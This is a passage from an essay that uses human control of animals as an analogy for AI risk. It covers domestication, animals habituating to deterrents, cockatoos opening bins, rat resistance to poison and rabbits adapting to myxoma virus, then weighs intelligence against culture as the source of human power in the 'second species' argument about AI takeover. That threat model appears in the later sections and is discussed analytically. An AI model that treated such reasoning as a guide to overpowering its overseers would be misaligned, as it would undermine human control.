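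*Dry habitats were crucibles of domestication in the evolution of agriculture* reports that ants domesticated their fungus crop "unconsciously", and finds that this happened in dry places. One plausible reason is that a fungus adapted to a moist nest couldn't easily escape into dry ground and mix with wild relatives. Damselfish may also have domesticated shrimps without planning to. *Domestication via the commensal pathway in a fish-invertebrate mutualism* describes damselfish that shelter swarms of tiny shrimps on the reef, where the shrimps' waste fertilises the algae the fish eat.

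A fungus has no motives, so the ants changed only its body. But the same process made wolves near a camp less afraid of people. The fungus and the commensal animals show that one species can transform another without understanding what it is doing. Domestication alone is therefore poor evidence of intelligence, and some of the most important cases of human control over animals began without anyone seeking control.

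Intelligence affected both speed and the choice of target. The ants farmed for roughly 30 million years before they had a fully domesticated crop, while the Siberian team bred tail-wagging foxes in under a decade. The team had a head start because its foxes came from farms, but that can't explain a gap this large. The ants also couldn't have decided to domesticate something else. A person who understands heredity can pick a trait, measure it and breed for it, if the animals breed in captivity and vary genetically in that trait.

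### How much of the animal world is domestic

By weight, domestic animals have almost replaced wild ones. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) estimated that livestock contain about 0.1 billion tonnes of carbon, humans 0.06 billion and all wild mammals 0.007 billion. Greenspoon and colleagues gave newer figures in total body weight. In 2023 they put wild mammals at just 6% of the mass of all mammals, according to Scientific American's *All of Humanity Weighs Six Times as Much as All Wild Mammals*. In *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), they follow the change over time:

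| | 1850s | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Wild mammals, on land and at sea | About 200 million tonnes | About 60 million tonnes |
| Humans and domesticated mammals | About 200 million tonnes | About 1,100 million tonnes |

Humans and livestock make up 98% of the weight of land mammals, according to Our World in Data's *Just ten species make up almost half the weight* (2025).

Estimates of the total weight of wild mammals are uncertain. Critics of the 2023 estimate used a method that gave 55 million tonnes for only 158 species. In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) reject that figure as unreasonably high. But livestock would still outweigh wild mammals even if the wild total were several times what Greenspoon and colleagues estimate.

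These numbers measure how far people have filled the world with animals they find useful, but not how well those animals obey, except poorly. Almost all the growth came thousands of years after people domesticated cattle and sheep, so it reflects more people and more feed rather than tamer animals. Much of the fall in wild mammals came from people killing them through whaling and hunting.

### What people gained and what it cost

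Control through breeding lasts a long time and continues when the controller is absent, while control through training often does badly on both measures. Shepherds in many countries leave guardian dogs with their flocks day and night. The dogs grow up among sheep, stay with them and drive off wolves without any command. A trained wolf would need a person there, and might still attack the sheep.

Domesticated animals have often lost the ability to live without people. Wild sheep shed their coats, but a Merino's wool keeps growing until somebody shears it. In 2015 rescuers near Canberra found a stray Merino that could hardly walk under about 41 kilograms of wool. Farmers have bred turkeys with such large breasts that commercial flocks depend on artificial insemination. In both cases people selected for something they could sell, and the animals became less able to survive or reproduce on their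 own.

Animals can depend on people without being under their control. Lord and colleagues define a domestic population as one that can't sustain itself outside surroundings that humans have created, whether or not anybody controls it. By their figures, 76 to 83% of the world's dogs live outside direct human control. A street dog needs a town's rubbish, but nobody there decides where it sleeps or which dogs it mates with. Free-living pigs, which descend largely from farm animals, do an estimated $800 million of damage a year in the United States.

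The stronger partner can become dependent too. The farming ants lost the ability to make arginine, a building block of protein, and now have to get it from their food. People who live close to livestock also catch diseases from the animals, and measles most likely came from the cattle virus rinderpest. Before vaccines, measles infected nearly every child.

Domestic animals also need somebody to keep paying for them. In 1996 the Siberian team had a breeding herd of 700 foxes. When Russia's economy collapsed, the team had no money for feed or salaries, and by 1999 it had cut the herd to 100. Until then it had covered most of its expenses by selling the pelts of culled foxes.

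## How animals learn and evolve their way out of control

The Siberian foxes changed in the direction people chose, but animals can also change in ways that free them from control. People often cause this by using the same method repeatedly. When they keep using one rat poison, for example, the rats that refuse to eat it or survive the dose produce the next generation.

Animals escape control through three processes, which run at very different speeds.

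| Process | What changes | Usual time | How it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | An animal stops reacting to a harmless signal | Weeks or months | Each animal mostly has to do it for itself |
| Learning and copying | An animal finds a way past an obstacle | Months or years | Others watch and imitate |
| Genetic resistance | A population becomes harder to kill | Several generations | Parents pass it to their young |

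### Bluffs wear off

Trainers use habituation to get a monkey used to a needle, but it works against a farmer who wants animals to stay afraid.

*Elk and Deer Habituate to Stationary Deterrents in an Agricultural Landscape* (Rutherford, St. Clair and Visscher, 2025) reports a 45-day test of motion-triggered speakers beside 15 crop fields on Vancouver Island, Canada. When an elk or deer came near, the speaker played the sounds of people, dogs, wolves, cougars or ordinary birds. The chance that an elk was alert during or after the sound fell from 86% on the first day to 55% on the last, and for deer it fell from 85% to 63%. Flashing lights doubled the share of visits in which elk fled, from 13% to 26%, but there was only weak evidence that the lights slowed habituation. A block of salt in front of each speaker gave the animals a reason to stay and find out that nothing happened, much as a crop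 would.

In *How long do anti-predator interventions remain effective?*, Khorozyan and Waltert (2019) searched for studies that had tracked damage by wild predators over time. They found 117 cases in which people protected livestock, crops or homes without killing or handling the predators, but only 26 of these, from 14 publications, had usable measurements from more than one period.

| Measure | Cases | Result |
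|---|---|---|
| Electric fences | 7 | Stopped all damage in five cases, for three months to three years |
| Shorter calving season, so that calves are at risk for less of the year | 4 | Stopped all damage for three years |
| Deterrents such as sounds, lights, chemicals and protective collars | 7 | Stopped all damage for five months at most |
| Guard dogs, llamas and alpacas | 4 | Began to weaken after one to five months |
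| Night corrals | 1 | Stopped all damage for two years |
| Herding | 1 | Cut damage by 44–47% for a year |
| Feeding carrion to bears | 2 | Damage increased |

The evidence in the table is weaker than it looks. All four calving cases come from one study, and several of the fence studies ended too early to show whether the fences would eventually fail. Khorozyan and Waltert also infer habituation from falling effectiveness, which can have other causes. The herders, for example, did worse partly because they were busy mending fences. In the llama study, attacks also fell in the unguarded flocks, which made the llamas seem to be becoming less effective.

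The advantage of electric fences has better support. Li, Burns and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Durations of Different Countermeasure Efficacies Against Wild Boar*, measured how many days passed before boars entered cornfields in north-eastern China. Boars got into unprotected plots after about two days. The best electric fences kept them out for up to 29 days, nearly the whole ripening period, and did so year after year. Red, yellow and green flashing lights also worked well at first but lost much of their effect over the years. The lights cost about a tenth as much per hectare, so they may suit a farmer who needs protection for only a season or two.

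People can bluff animals very successfully, but usually not for long. Elk that come back to a loudspeaker a few times without getting hurt learn that the threat is empty, even if they don't know what a loudspeaker is. A working electric fence is not a bluff, because an animal that tests it gets a shock.

### The battle over Sydney's bins

In Sydney, sulphur-crested cockatoos have learned to open household bins to get food. The bird pries up the lid with its beak, holds it, walks along the rim and flips the lid over. Residents had reported this in three suburbs before 2018 and in 44 by late 2019, according to *Innovation and geographic spread of a complex foraging culture* (Klump, Martin and colleagues, 2021).

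Klump and colleagues used 1,396 reports from residents to test whether cockatoos copied the trick from one another or each invented it separately. Copying should make the trick turn up next in suburbs within flying distance of those that already have it, while separate inventions should be scattered across the city. The researchers estimated that copying explained the trick's arrival in 94% of the suburbs. They also found a second, separate invention in the north of the city. Technique varied more between birds that lived further apart, as it would if birds learned from their neighbours.

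Few cockatoos have learned to open bins. At one site where the researchers had marked most of the birds, nine of 114 opened a bin, and 27 others tried and failed. A barrier that keeps out more than 90% of the birds can still leave rubbish all over the street, because one skilled bird opens the bin for the others and shows them how to do it.

Residents can't lock their bins against cockatoos, because the lid has to fall open when the rubbish truck tips the bin. Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *Battle of the bins* reports that they have instead tried methods such as putting bricks and stones on the lid, strapping water bottles to it, using ropes to stop it flipping and jamming the hinge with sticks. Audubon's *Wild Cockatoos and Humans Compete for a Rubbish Prize* counts more than 50 strategies. Bricks often failed, and Scientific American describes a video of a cockatoo nudging one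 off before opening the bin. The most common reason residents gave for changing their method was that the birds had got past the previous one.

People copied each other too. One resident whose bricks no longer kept the cockatoos out asked neighbours across a highway, who suggested sticks, which worked (Cosmos' *Cockatoos teach each other to open bins*). Klump, Major and colleagues (2022) report in *Is bin-opening in cockatoos leading to an innovation arms race with humans?* that residents' methods became more effective over time. People can also explain a method to someone who has never seen it, which cockatoos can't do. So people probably have the advantage, but they have to keep working to maintain it. The city could have avoided most of the contest by using different bins.

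### Why rats avoid poisoned bait

Rats are wary of new food and usually eat only a little at first. If a fast-acting poison makes a rat ill without killing it, the rat avoids that taste afterwards, even if the illness began several hours after the meal. Exterminators call this bait shyness, and it means a failed poisoning can make the next attempt harder.

Exterminators found two ways around rats' fear of new things. They put out unpoisoned food for several days, until the rats had habituated to it and ate it freely, and only then added the poison. In the 1950s they also began to use warfarin, which kills days or weeks after treatment begins. According to *VKORC1 sequence variants associated with resistance to anticoagulant rodenticides*, this delay makes such poisons especially suitable for such wary rats. By the time a rat feels ill, it has eaten the bait many times and has little chance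 of connecting the bait with the illness.

Rats don't seem to warn each other about poisoned food. They learn what to eat by smelling food on another rat's breath, but in experiments by the psychologist Bennett Galef and colleagues, they learned to like a food even when the rat they smelled it on was ill. If rats copied each other's food aversions as readily as cockatoos copy bin-opening, they would be much harder to poison.

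### Orcas that break rudders

In the summer of 2020, orcas off Spain and Portugal began ramming sailing boats and breaking their rudders. *Orcas and boat attacks* (Follows, 2026) reports about 40 incidents that summer. In one, the coastguard told a skipper to stop the engine, drop the sails and be as boring as possible. Up to a dozen orcas kept hitting the boat anyway. They lost interest only when he sailed towards a fishing boat.

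The advice to stop made sense if the orcas wanted to chase a moving boat. But many researchers suspect that the orcas are playing. If so, a rudder that moves when pushed may be reward enough, and the crew can't withhold it. Since 2024, Spain's government has advised crews to stay near the coast and, if orcas approach, to keep going towards shallow water.

These measures had not ended the attacks by 2026. On 23 July orcas targeted four boats off north-western Spain and sank one, the yacht Idem, without harming the two people aboard (Gegan (2026), in *Orcas Are Sinking Boats in Spain Again*). The next day they disabled another yacht. Maule (2026), in *Killer whales sink another boat off the coast of Spain*, reports that roughly 15 of the fewer than 50 orcas in the population are involved, and that young orcas appear to pick up the habit by watching adults. A research boat met 26 different orcas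 in seven encounters. Eight of the orcas touched the boat, and juveniles made most of the contact (Green Savers' *Orcas ibéricas interagiram com barco de investigação em sete episódios desde 2018* (2026)).

People could easily kill 15 orcas, but they choose not to because the population is critically endangered and the law protects it. In August 2026, however, the authorities were investigating how one Iberian orca had been shot (ENIKOS's *Ισπανία* (2026)). Being able to exterminate these animals has not enabled people, after six years, to make them leave rudders alone.

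### How a resistance gene takes over

Warfarin solved the problem of bait shyness, but within about ten years some rats on Scottish farms were surviving it. Warfarin blocks an enzyme that rats need to recycle vitamin K. Without the vitamin, their blood can't clot and they die of internal bleeding. *Analysis of vkorc1 polymorphisms in Norway rats* explains that changing a single letter in the gene for part of this enzyme can make a rat resistant.

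No rat has to learn anything for this to happen. Suppose one in 10,000 copies of the gene is the resistant version, and a rat needs only one such copy to survive. In each generation the poison kills 90% of ordinary rats and no resistant ones. If p is the share of gene copies that are resistant, the share in the next generation is

p / (1 − 0.9(1 − p)²)

| Generation | Rats that are resistant | Rats that the poison kills |
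|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 90% |
| 3 | 2% | 88% |
| 4 | 16% | 76% |
| 5 | 57% | 39% |
| 6 | 81% | 17% |

The exterminator sees almost no change for three generations, but by the sixth the poison is nearly useless. Rats can breed at two or three months old, so six generations could take less than two years. As with the Brelands' pigs, early success is weak evidence of how long control will last.

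A deadlier poison makes resistance spread faster, unless the population is small enough to kill completely. If the poison kills 99% of ordinary rats, more than half of the population is resistant by the third generation. But suppose one in 10,000 copies of the gene confers resistance. A group of 1,000 rats has 2,000 copies, so there is an 82% chance that it has no resistant ones (0.9999²⁰⁰⁰). This helps to explain why poison can clear an island but not a city, where a million rats would include about 200 resistant ones.

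Real resistance usually spreads more slowly, because ordinary rats move in from places without poison and because resistance can have drawbacks, such as a greater need for vitamin K. It has still spread widely. *The screening for anticoagulant rodenticide gene VKORC1 polymorphism* notes reports of it from around the world since the 1960s. Chemists responded in the 1970s with stronger poisons of the same type, which can partially overcome the resistance, according to *Distribution and frequency of Vkorc1 polymorphisms in house mice and Norway rats*. *VKORC1 mutations in rodent populations of a tropical city-state* warns that if these poisons fail too, cities may have to rely more on traps and other physical methods, at greater cost.

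Insects have done the same thing faster. Houseflies in Sweden were resistant to DDT by 1947, only a few years after it came into general use. Some resistant insects make enzymes that break the poison down, and others have altered nerve proteins that it can't bind to. Of 88 countries that gave the World Health Organization data on malaria mosquitoes for 2010 to 2020, 78 had found resistance to at least one class of insecticide.

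### Rabbits and the myxoma virus

In 1950 Australian scientists infected wild rabbits with myxoma virus, which is harmless to its natural host in South America but kills European rabbits. It spread poorly at the test sites and seemed to die out. In December it reappeared, mosquitoes carried it across much of south-eastern Australia, and rabbit numbers fell by more than 90%. Kerr, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, call the spread unexpected and unprecedented.

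The virus then became less deadly. Milder strains spread better because they kept rabbits alive and infectious for longer, so each rabbit infected more mosquitoes. The mildest strains spread less well because the rabbits' immune systems got rid of them. Meanwhile, the rabbits that survived each epidemic had young that were harder for the virus to kill.

To separate the two changes, each year researchers caught young rabbits that had never had the disease and infected them with the same strain. Near Lake Urana in New South Wales, the share that died fell from 90% to 26% over seven yearly epidemics. The table adds figures from *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* and *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* (Cooke, Taggart and Patel, 2023).

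| Virus | Rabbits | Share that died |
|---|---|---|
| Original strain | Laboratory rabbits | 99.8% |
| Strains that later dominated in the wild | Laboratory rabbits | 60–95% |
| Original strain | Wild rabbits from Ouyen, Victoria, in 1961 | 71% |
| A milder strain | Wild rabbits from Lake Urana, at the start | 90% |
| The same milder strain | Wild rabbits from Lake Urana, seven epidemics later | 26% |

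The same thing happened in Britain, where the virus at first killed an estimated 99% of wild rabbits. Resistance came more slowly there, but by 1976 nearly 80% of the rabbits from one site survived a strain of moderate strength.

Some virus strains from the 1990s kill laboratory rabbits by destroying their immune defences. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways* interprets this as an adaptation to resistant rabbits. Cooke and colleagues doubt that a simple arms race explains the history. They find that the rabbits' resistance rose quickly for ten years, hardly changed for the next ten to fifteen, and then rose again. It may have stalled partly because rabbits had become so numerous that they ran short of food. Many young rabbits recovered from the disease and then starved, so resistance did them little good.

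MIRI argues that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent and adaptive party. In this case the less intelligent party, the rabbits, was the more adaptive one. The scientists understood what was happening within two years, because the virologist Frank Fenner was already measuring it, but understanding it didn't stop it. Each year a rabbit population produces thousands of slightly different immune systems, and the virus kills the rabbits whose immune systems don't protect them.

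### Changing the method first

People can stay ahead by replacing a method before the animals have fully overcome it. In 1968, Australian scientists began to release European rabbit fleas so that myxoma virus could also spread in winter and in places with few mosquitoes. Rabbit numbers fell again, then partly recovered. In the mid-1990s a second disease, rabbit haemorrhagic disease, reduced them again. Cooke and colleagues value the biological control of rabbits at well over a billion Australian dollars a year. Together, these methods have controlled rabbit numbers for more than 70 years, which no single method would have done.

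Planning accounts for only part of this success. Myxoma virus spread widely after its trials seemed to have failed, and the second disease escaped from an island quarantine station before anyone had approved its release. Monitoring has also lapsed, and nobody has measured the rabbits' resistance to myxomatosis for almost 30 years.

Using two methods at once can work better than using one after the other. If one rat in 5,000 resists one poison, and one in 5,000 resists a second, unrelated poison, only one in 25 million resists both, and a city of a million rats probably has none. Doctors treat HIV and tuberculosis with several drugs at once for the same reason. The poisons have to be unrelated, but the stronger rat poisons of the 1970s attack the same enzyme as warfarin. *Gold-standard experiments to deter predators from attacking farm animals* also describes a mix of deterrents as safer than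 a single one.

The best example of people adapting before a pest does is the pink bollworm, a moth whose caterpillars eat cotton. In 1996 American farmers began to plant cotton engineered to produce a toxin that kills the caterpillars. Regulators expected resistance and made farmers plant some ordinary cotton nearby. Moths from the ordinary cotton mated with the few resistant ones, and the toxin still killed most of their offspring because a caterpillar needs two copies of the resistance gene to survive it. In 2006, while this method was still working, Arizona's growers began to plant almost nothing but toxic cotton. They also had aircraft release billions of sterile moths to mate with any survivors. In 2018 the US government declared the pink bollworm eradicated from the country's cotton-growing areas.

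Indian farmers grew cotton with the same toxin against the same moth, but most did not plant the ordinary cotton, which they would have lost to caterpillars. Resistant moths appeared there within ten years.

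## How much of the human advantage is intelligence

American growers got rid of the pink bollworm and Indian growers failed to, though the two groups were equally intelligent. The Americans had stricter regulators, a supply of sterile moths and decades of other people's research. The difference in their results seems to count against the second species argument, that humans control other animals mainly because of their intelligence.

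### Alice, Bob and stored knowledge

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that humans are powerful largely because they share and accumulate discoveries. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Much of Bob's power comes from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them. Bob can also coordinate with millions of people through banks and the internet, while Alice had at best an occasional meeting of several tribes.

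Cumulative culture is the knowledge and tools that people pass on and improve until no one could have invented them alone. Most of the methods people use to control animals come from it. The people who taught macaques to give blood followed a written plan, and an exterminator who puts out warfarin doesn't need to know how it works.

Grace adds that within a single society, geniuses live much like everyone else. A person twice as clever as anyone alive would get a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, not technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project still took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the century.

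Grace's argument is a strong objection to the idea that one somewhat superhuman mind could quickly overpower everybody, but a weaker objection to the idea that a large group of such minds could. She guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating, so her argument changes how we explain human power more than what we should expect from AI.

### Explorers without culture and apes with it

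The anthropologist Joseph Henrich tests the culture explanation in his book *The Secret of Our Success* by looking at intelligent people who lacked the right knowledge, European explorers stranded in places where other people lived well. In *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader summarizes his argument this way: most people alive today would soon die in their ancestors' environment unless hunter-gatherers taught them how to live there.

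In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran short of food at Cooper Creek, in the Australian desert. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers learned to gather and grind nardoo themselves, but apparently skipped some of the steps that make it safe. Badly prepared nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Wills wrote in his diary that he was growing weaker even though he had plenty of nardoo to eat. He and Burke died that winter. King went to live with the Yandruwandha, and a rescue party found him alive in September.

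Wills could not have worked out that the enzyme existed, however clever he was, because chemists didn't discover vitamins until the next century. The Yandruwandha didn't know about vitamins either, but they had a recipe that worked, much as Roman beekeepers used smoke without knowing why it worked.

Stories like this are easy to cherry-pick, and some stranded people do better. Alexander Selkirk lived alone on a Pacific island for more than four years from 1704. He chased down wild goats for meat, but he had brought a gun and a hatchet, and earlier sailors had left the goats there. Comparing the explorers with the Yandruwandha also can't show how much intelligence matters between species, because both groups were human.

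The best test of how much of the human advantage comes from intelligence, rather than culture, is to raise an animal in human culture. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began to raise a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son. She was ahead of him on some tasks at first, but after nine months she hadn't learned to speak, and he had started to copy her food barks. Another couple, Keith and Catherine Hayes, raised a chimpanzee called Viki as their child, and after years of training she could say about four words. Speech is an unfair test, because chimpanzees have poor control of their voices. Chimpanzees that learned signs did much better, and some learned more than a hundred, but none came close to the language an ordinary child picks up.

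Grace's opponents are right that culture itself needs cognitive ability. Since both are necessary, it makes little sense to ask what percentage each contributes, just as nobody can say what percentage of a field's area comes from its length. But we can ask what happens when only one changes. Human brains haven't grown in the last 10,000 years, so the enormous rise in human power over that time came almost entirely from culture and larger societies. By contrast, the difference between Viki and a child in the same house came from their brains.

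Over many generations, learning from others and the ability to solve problems alone may also affect each other. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, gave problems to orangutans in zoos. Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, solved them better than the more solitary Bornean ones living under similar conditions. This suggests that a species with more chances to learn from others evolves to be better at solving problems alone, though a comparison of only two species can't establish it.

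### What toddlers do better than apes

Young children should beat apes at everything if humans have more intelligence of every kind, but should first pull ahead on social tasks if humans are specialised for learning from each other. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested these predictions by giving 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks. The table gives the share of correct responses overall and on some of the tasks.

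| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone solve it | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Pointing at a cup to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
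| Following someone's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |

The overall scores fit the second prediction very well. Chimpanzees matched the children on physical tasks and scored half as much on social ones.

But much of the social gap comes from one task with only three trials, which required learning from a demonstration. The social score is the average of three groups of tasks, and this task is one of those groups by itself. Without it, the children would score about 69% and the chimpanzees 49%, which cuts the gap from 38 points to 20. Herrmann and colleagues also say that apes often prefer to solve a problem in their own way, so a low score may not mean they couldn't copy. This hardly matters for building up a culture, because an ape that doesn't copy doesn't gain the knowledge, whether or not it could have copied.

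De Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008), in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, object that the apes faced a tester of another species, while the children had a parent beside them and heard spoken instructions. Herrmann and colleagues reply that the children were shyer with the strangers than the apes were, and that the one study to compare human and ape demonstrators found no difference. They accept that apes are good at social learning.

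*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons had results largely comparable to those of apes on the same tests. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Either apes aren't much cleverer than monkeys and ravens, or the tests are too coarse to pick up the difference. If the tests are too coarse, the tie between children and chimpanzees on the physical tasks is weaker evidence of equal ability than it seems.

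Age also matters in this comparison, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were toddlers with most of their mental development ahead of them. Herrmann and colleagues think children later overtake apes on physical problems mainly because they absorb their culture's knowledge. Some of that gain must also come from continued brain growth, and tests on toddlers can't separate the two causes.

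### Why elephants don't rule gnats

Among other animals, the smarter ones are not generally in charge, as they should be if control came from individual intelligence. Grace points out that elephants don't rule gnats. The post that opens *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* adds the example of chimpanzees, which have a strong reason to want control because they live alongside leopards and lions that fairly often kill them. The writer, who admits to being no expert, knows of no general pattern in which smarter animals wipe out less intelligent ones that threaten them, or in which the smartest species in an area controls it.

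The usual reply is that intelligence gives control only past some threshold, but this leaves open what the threshold is. Readers of the post suggest language, large-scale cooperation, passing knowledge between generations, or the ability to make weapons better than other animals' teeth and claws. Only humans have crossed all of these thresholds, so evidence from animals can't show which one matters or how much control a further advantage over humans would give. The post treats it as an open question whether there is a second threshold above human intelligence. One reader argues that there can't be, because a species either accumulates culture or doesn't, and those that do differ only in how fast they accumulate it.

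The extinction of many of the largest mammals suggests that humans have been more powerful than chimpanzees for at least the last 50,000 years. Another reader, however, quotes the writer David Chapman, who says that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. If he is right, the human brain gave humans very little extra power before the technology of the last few thousand years.

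### Mammoths, giant kangaroos and early hunters

Most of the world's biggest land animals died out between about 50,000 and a few thousand years ago. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) report in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* that only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating mammal weighing a tonne or more survived. In Australia and most of the Americas, the losses came before anyone there farmed. If people caused them, small bands with spears and fire had a far greater effect on other species than any other ape has had.

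Svenning and colleagues conclude that people were the main cause of the extinctions and that climate had little to do with them. The extinctions happened at different times in different regions, from 60,000–40,000 years ago in Australia and New Guinea to about 1,000 years ago in Madagascar and 600 in New Zealand, which a single global change in climate wouldn't produce. Earlier ice ages were just as severe but didn't selectively kill off large animals. Elephants and their relatives had lived through many such changes, over 18 million years in Europe and 16 million in North America. Spores of dung fungi, preserved in the mud of lakes and bogs, also show how many large plant-eaters lived nearby. In eastern North America the spores declined before the sharp cold spell that some researchers blame, and in Australia they declined about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was fairly steady.

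There is much less direct evidence of hunting. *Destructive by nature?* notes that archaeological sites with remains of these animals are rare, and that two sophisticated modelling studies recently reached opposite conclusions, one attributing the extinctions to climate and the other to people. Cut marks on a bone don't always show that people hunted the animal. *Australia's First Peoples* re-examined a giant kangaroo's shin bone from Mammoth Cave and found that people had probably cut it after it had dried out or fossilised, perhaps while collecting fossils.

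*Collagen fingerprinting and sequence analysis provides a molecular phylogeny* reports that Australia had lost nearly 90% of its land species over 44 kilograms by about 46,000 years ago. It also reports that people may have arrived as early as 65,000 years ago, so they could have lived alongside these animals for nearly 20,000 years. For South America, *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks* describes the evidence as inconclusive on whether hunters, climate or both caused the extinctions.

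Hunters could have wiped out very large animals even after a long overlap, because these animals breed so slowly. Suppose a population can grow by at most 5% a year. Hunters who kill more than 4.8% of it each year (the removal threshold, 1 − 1/1.05) will make it shrink. If they kill 6% a year, the population halves about every 53 years, and 100,000 animals are gone in under 900 years. No hunter would see much change in a lifetime. The global pattern suggests that people are the most likely main cause of the extinctions, and the recent island extinctions are the clearest cases, but how much people contributed on each continent is still uncertain.

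Even if people were the main cause, intelligence alone doesn't explain the timing. *Homo sapiens* had existed for at least 150,000 years before most of these losses, and what changed was where people lived, how many there were and what they could make. Africa, where people had lived longest, lost far fewer species, perhaps because its animals had evolved alongside human hunters and learned to fear them.

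The hunters also probably didn't mean to exterminate any species. People who lived on mammoth meat had no reason to want the last mammoth dead, and nobody could have counted mammoths across a continent. The extinctions are good evidence that early humans had enormous effects on other animals, but poor evidence that they controlled them.

### Intelligence and power among people

People in the same society share a language, laws and technology, so comparing them helps show how much power intelligence itself gives. The advantage seems modest. Grace roughly estimates that someone with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of people, can expect to earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. Elected politicians are only somewhat smarter than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, doesn't have much influence.

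In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls once defining intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across many domains. Someone replied that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepts the point. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people don't have the most of it, and "the physicists are not running the world." He thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you.

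For example, General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, ran the Manhattan Project and had authority over some of the best physicists alive. Groves was able, but he didn't need to outthink von Neumann, because he had government money and legal authority, and the scientists mostly wanted the project to succeed. Ordinary organisations contain many milder versions of Hinton's example of a baby controlling its mother, although the gap in intelligence between a general and a physicist is tiny compared with the one Hinton has in mind.

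Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, but a country's average IQ is strongly related to how well the country does. The comparison between countries is weak evidence, because test data from many countries are poor. Rich countries also have better schools and food, so much of the relationship may come from wealth raising scores.

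A more general problem with drawing conclusions from differences among people is that the differences may be too small. Suppose a person's influence is the sum of ability and everything else, such as luck, money and friends. If ability varies with a standard deviation of 15 and everything else with one of 40, the correlation between ability and influence is only 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match. If ability varied with a standard deviation of 100, the correlation would be 0.93. Each point of ability would add the same amount of influence in both cases, but in the first case other things would mostly hide its effect.

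Grace doubts that the human range is so narrow. In chess, the best and worst players are about 2,000 rating points apart, so the worst would expect to score about one point in 100,000 games against the best. She estimates, from guesses on a chess forum, that the gap between amateur play and random moves is 400 to 2,800 points, so the human range could be a large part of the whole scale. Computers also took from the 1950s to 1997 to go from amateur to world-champion level.

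The chess example is limited evidence because ratings depend heavily on years of practice. The worst player may be nearly as intelligent as the champion and just have learned less. The narrow-range argument is therefore a fair reason not to infer from salaries and elections that a huge cognitive advantage would be worth little, but it isn't evidence that the advantage would be worth a lot.

Some very clever people also don't want power, and those who do may start far behind. Grace distinguishes two easily confused claims and knows of no theoretical reason to believe either. The first is that an agent with more control now will tend to gain an even greater share. The second is that a more intelligent agent will gain ground even if its rival starts with more of everything else, including money and allies.

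### Luuk's model of intelligence, knowledge and permitted action

*Estimating Returns to Intelligence vs Numbers, Strength and Looks*, a question posted on LessWrong, asks whether anyone has tried to measure how quickly control rises with intelligence. The writer hadn't seen an attempt. Hendrik Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, now offers a mathematical model of part of the problem. Luuk separates three things:

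- Intelligence (I) is how well an agent chooses which ideas to test, compared with another agent that has the same knowledge.
- Knowledge (K) is what the agent can look up without doing new experiments or gaining new access.
- Permitted action (C) is what the agent is allowed and able to do. Luuk calls this "control", but it covers only the actions available to an agent, whether or not they bring about the result it wants.

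Each gets a score from 0 to 1, and the agent's impact is IKC + KC + C. A vet who invents a new sedative for tigers needs all three (IKC). A vet who follows a dosing chart needs only knowledge and access to the tiger (KC), and a visitor who opens the tiger's gate by mistake needs only access (C).

Permitted action looks decisive in the formula largely because of how the formula is constructed. It can be rewritten as C(1 + K + IK), so doubling C always doubles the total. Even with perfect knowledge, raising intelligence from 0 to 1 increases the total by only half, from 2C to 3C. Luuk presents the formula as a way of keeping track of the routes to impact, not as a measured law, so it can't settle how much intelligence matters.

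The second part of the model is about how fast an agent finds ideas that work. At each step, the agent picks one idea from a pool and tests it. A fraction r of the ideas are productive. With probability β, which stands for intelligence, the agent picks the best idea available. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability r. Its chance of success at each step is therefore

π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

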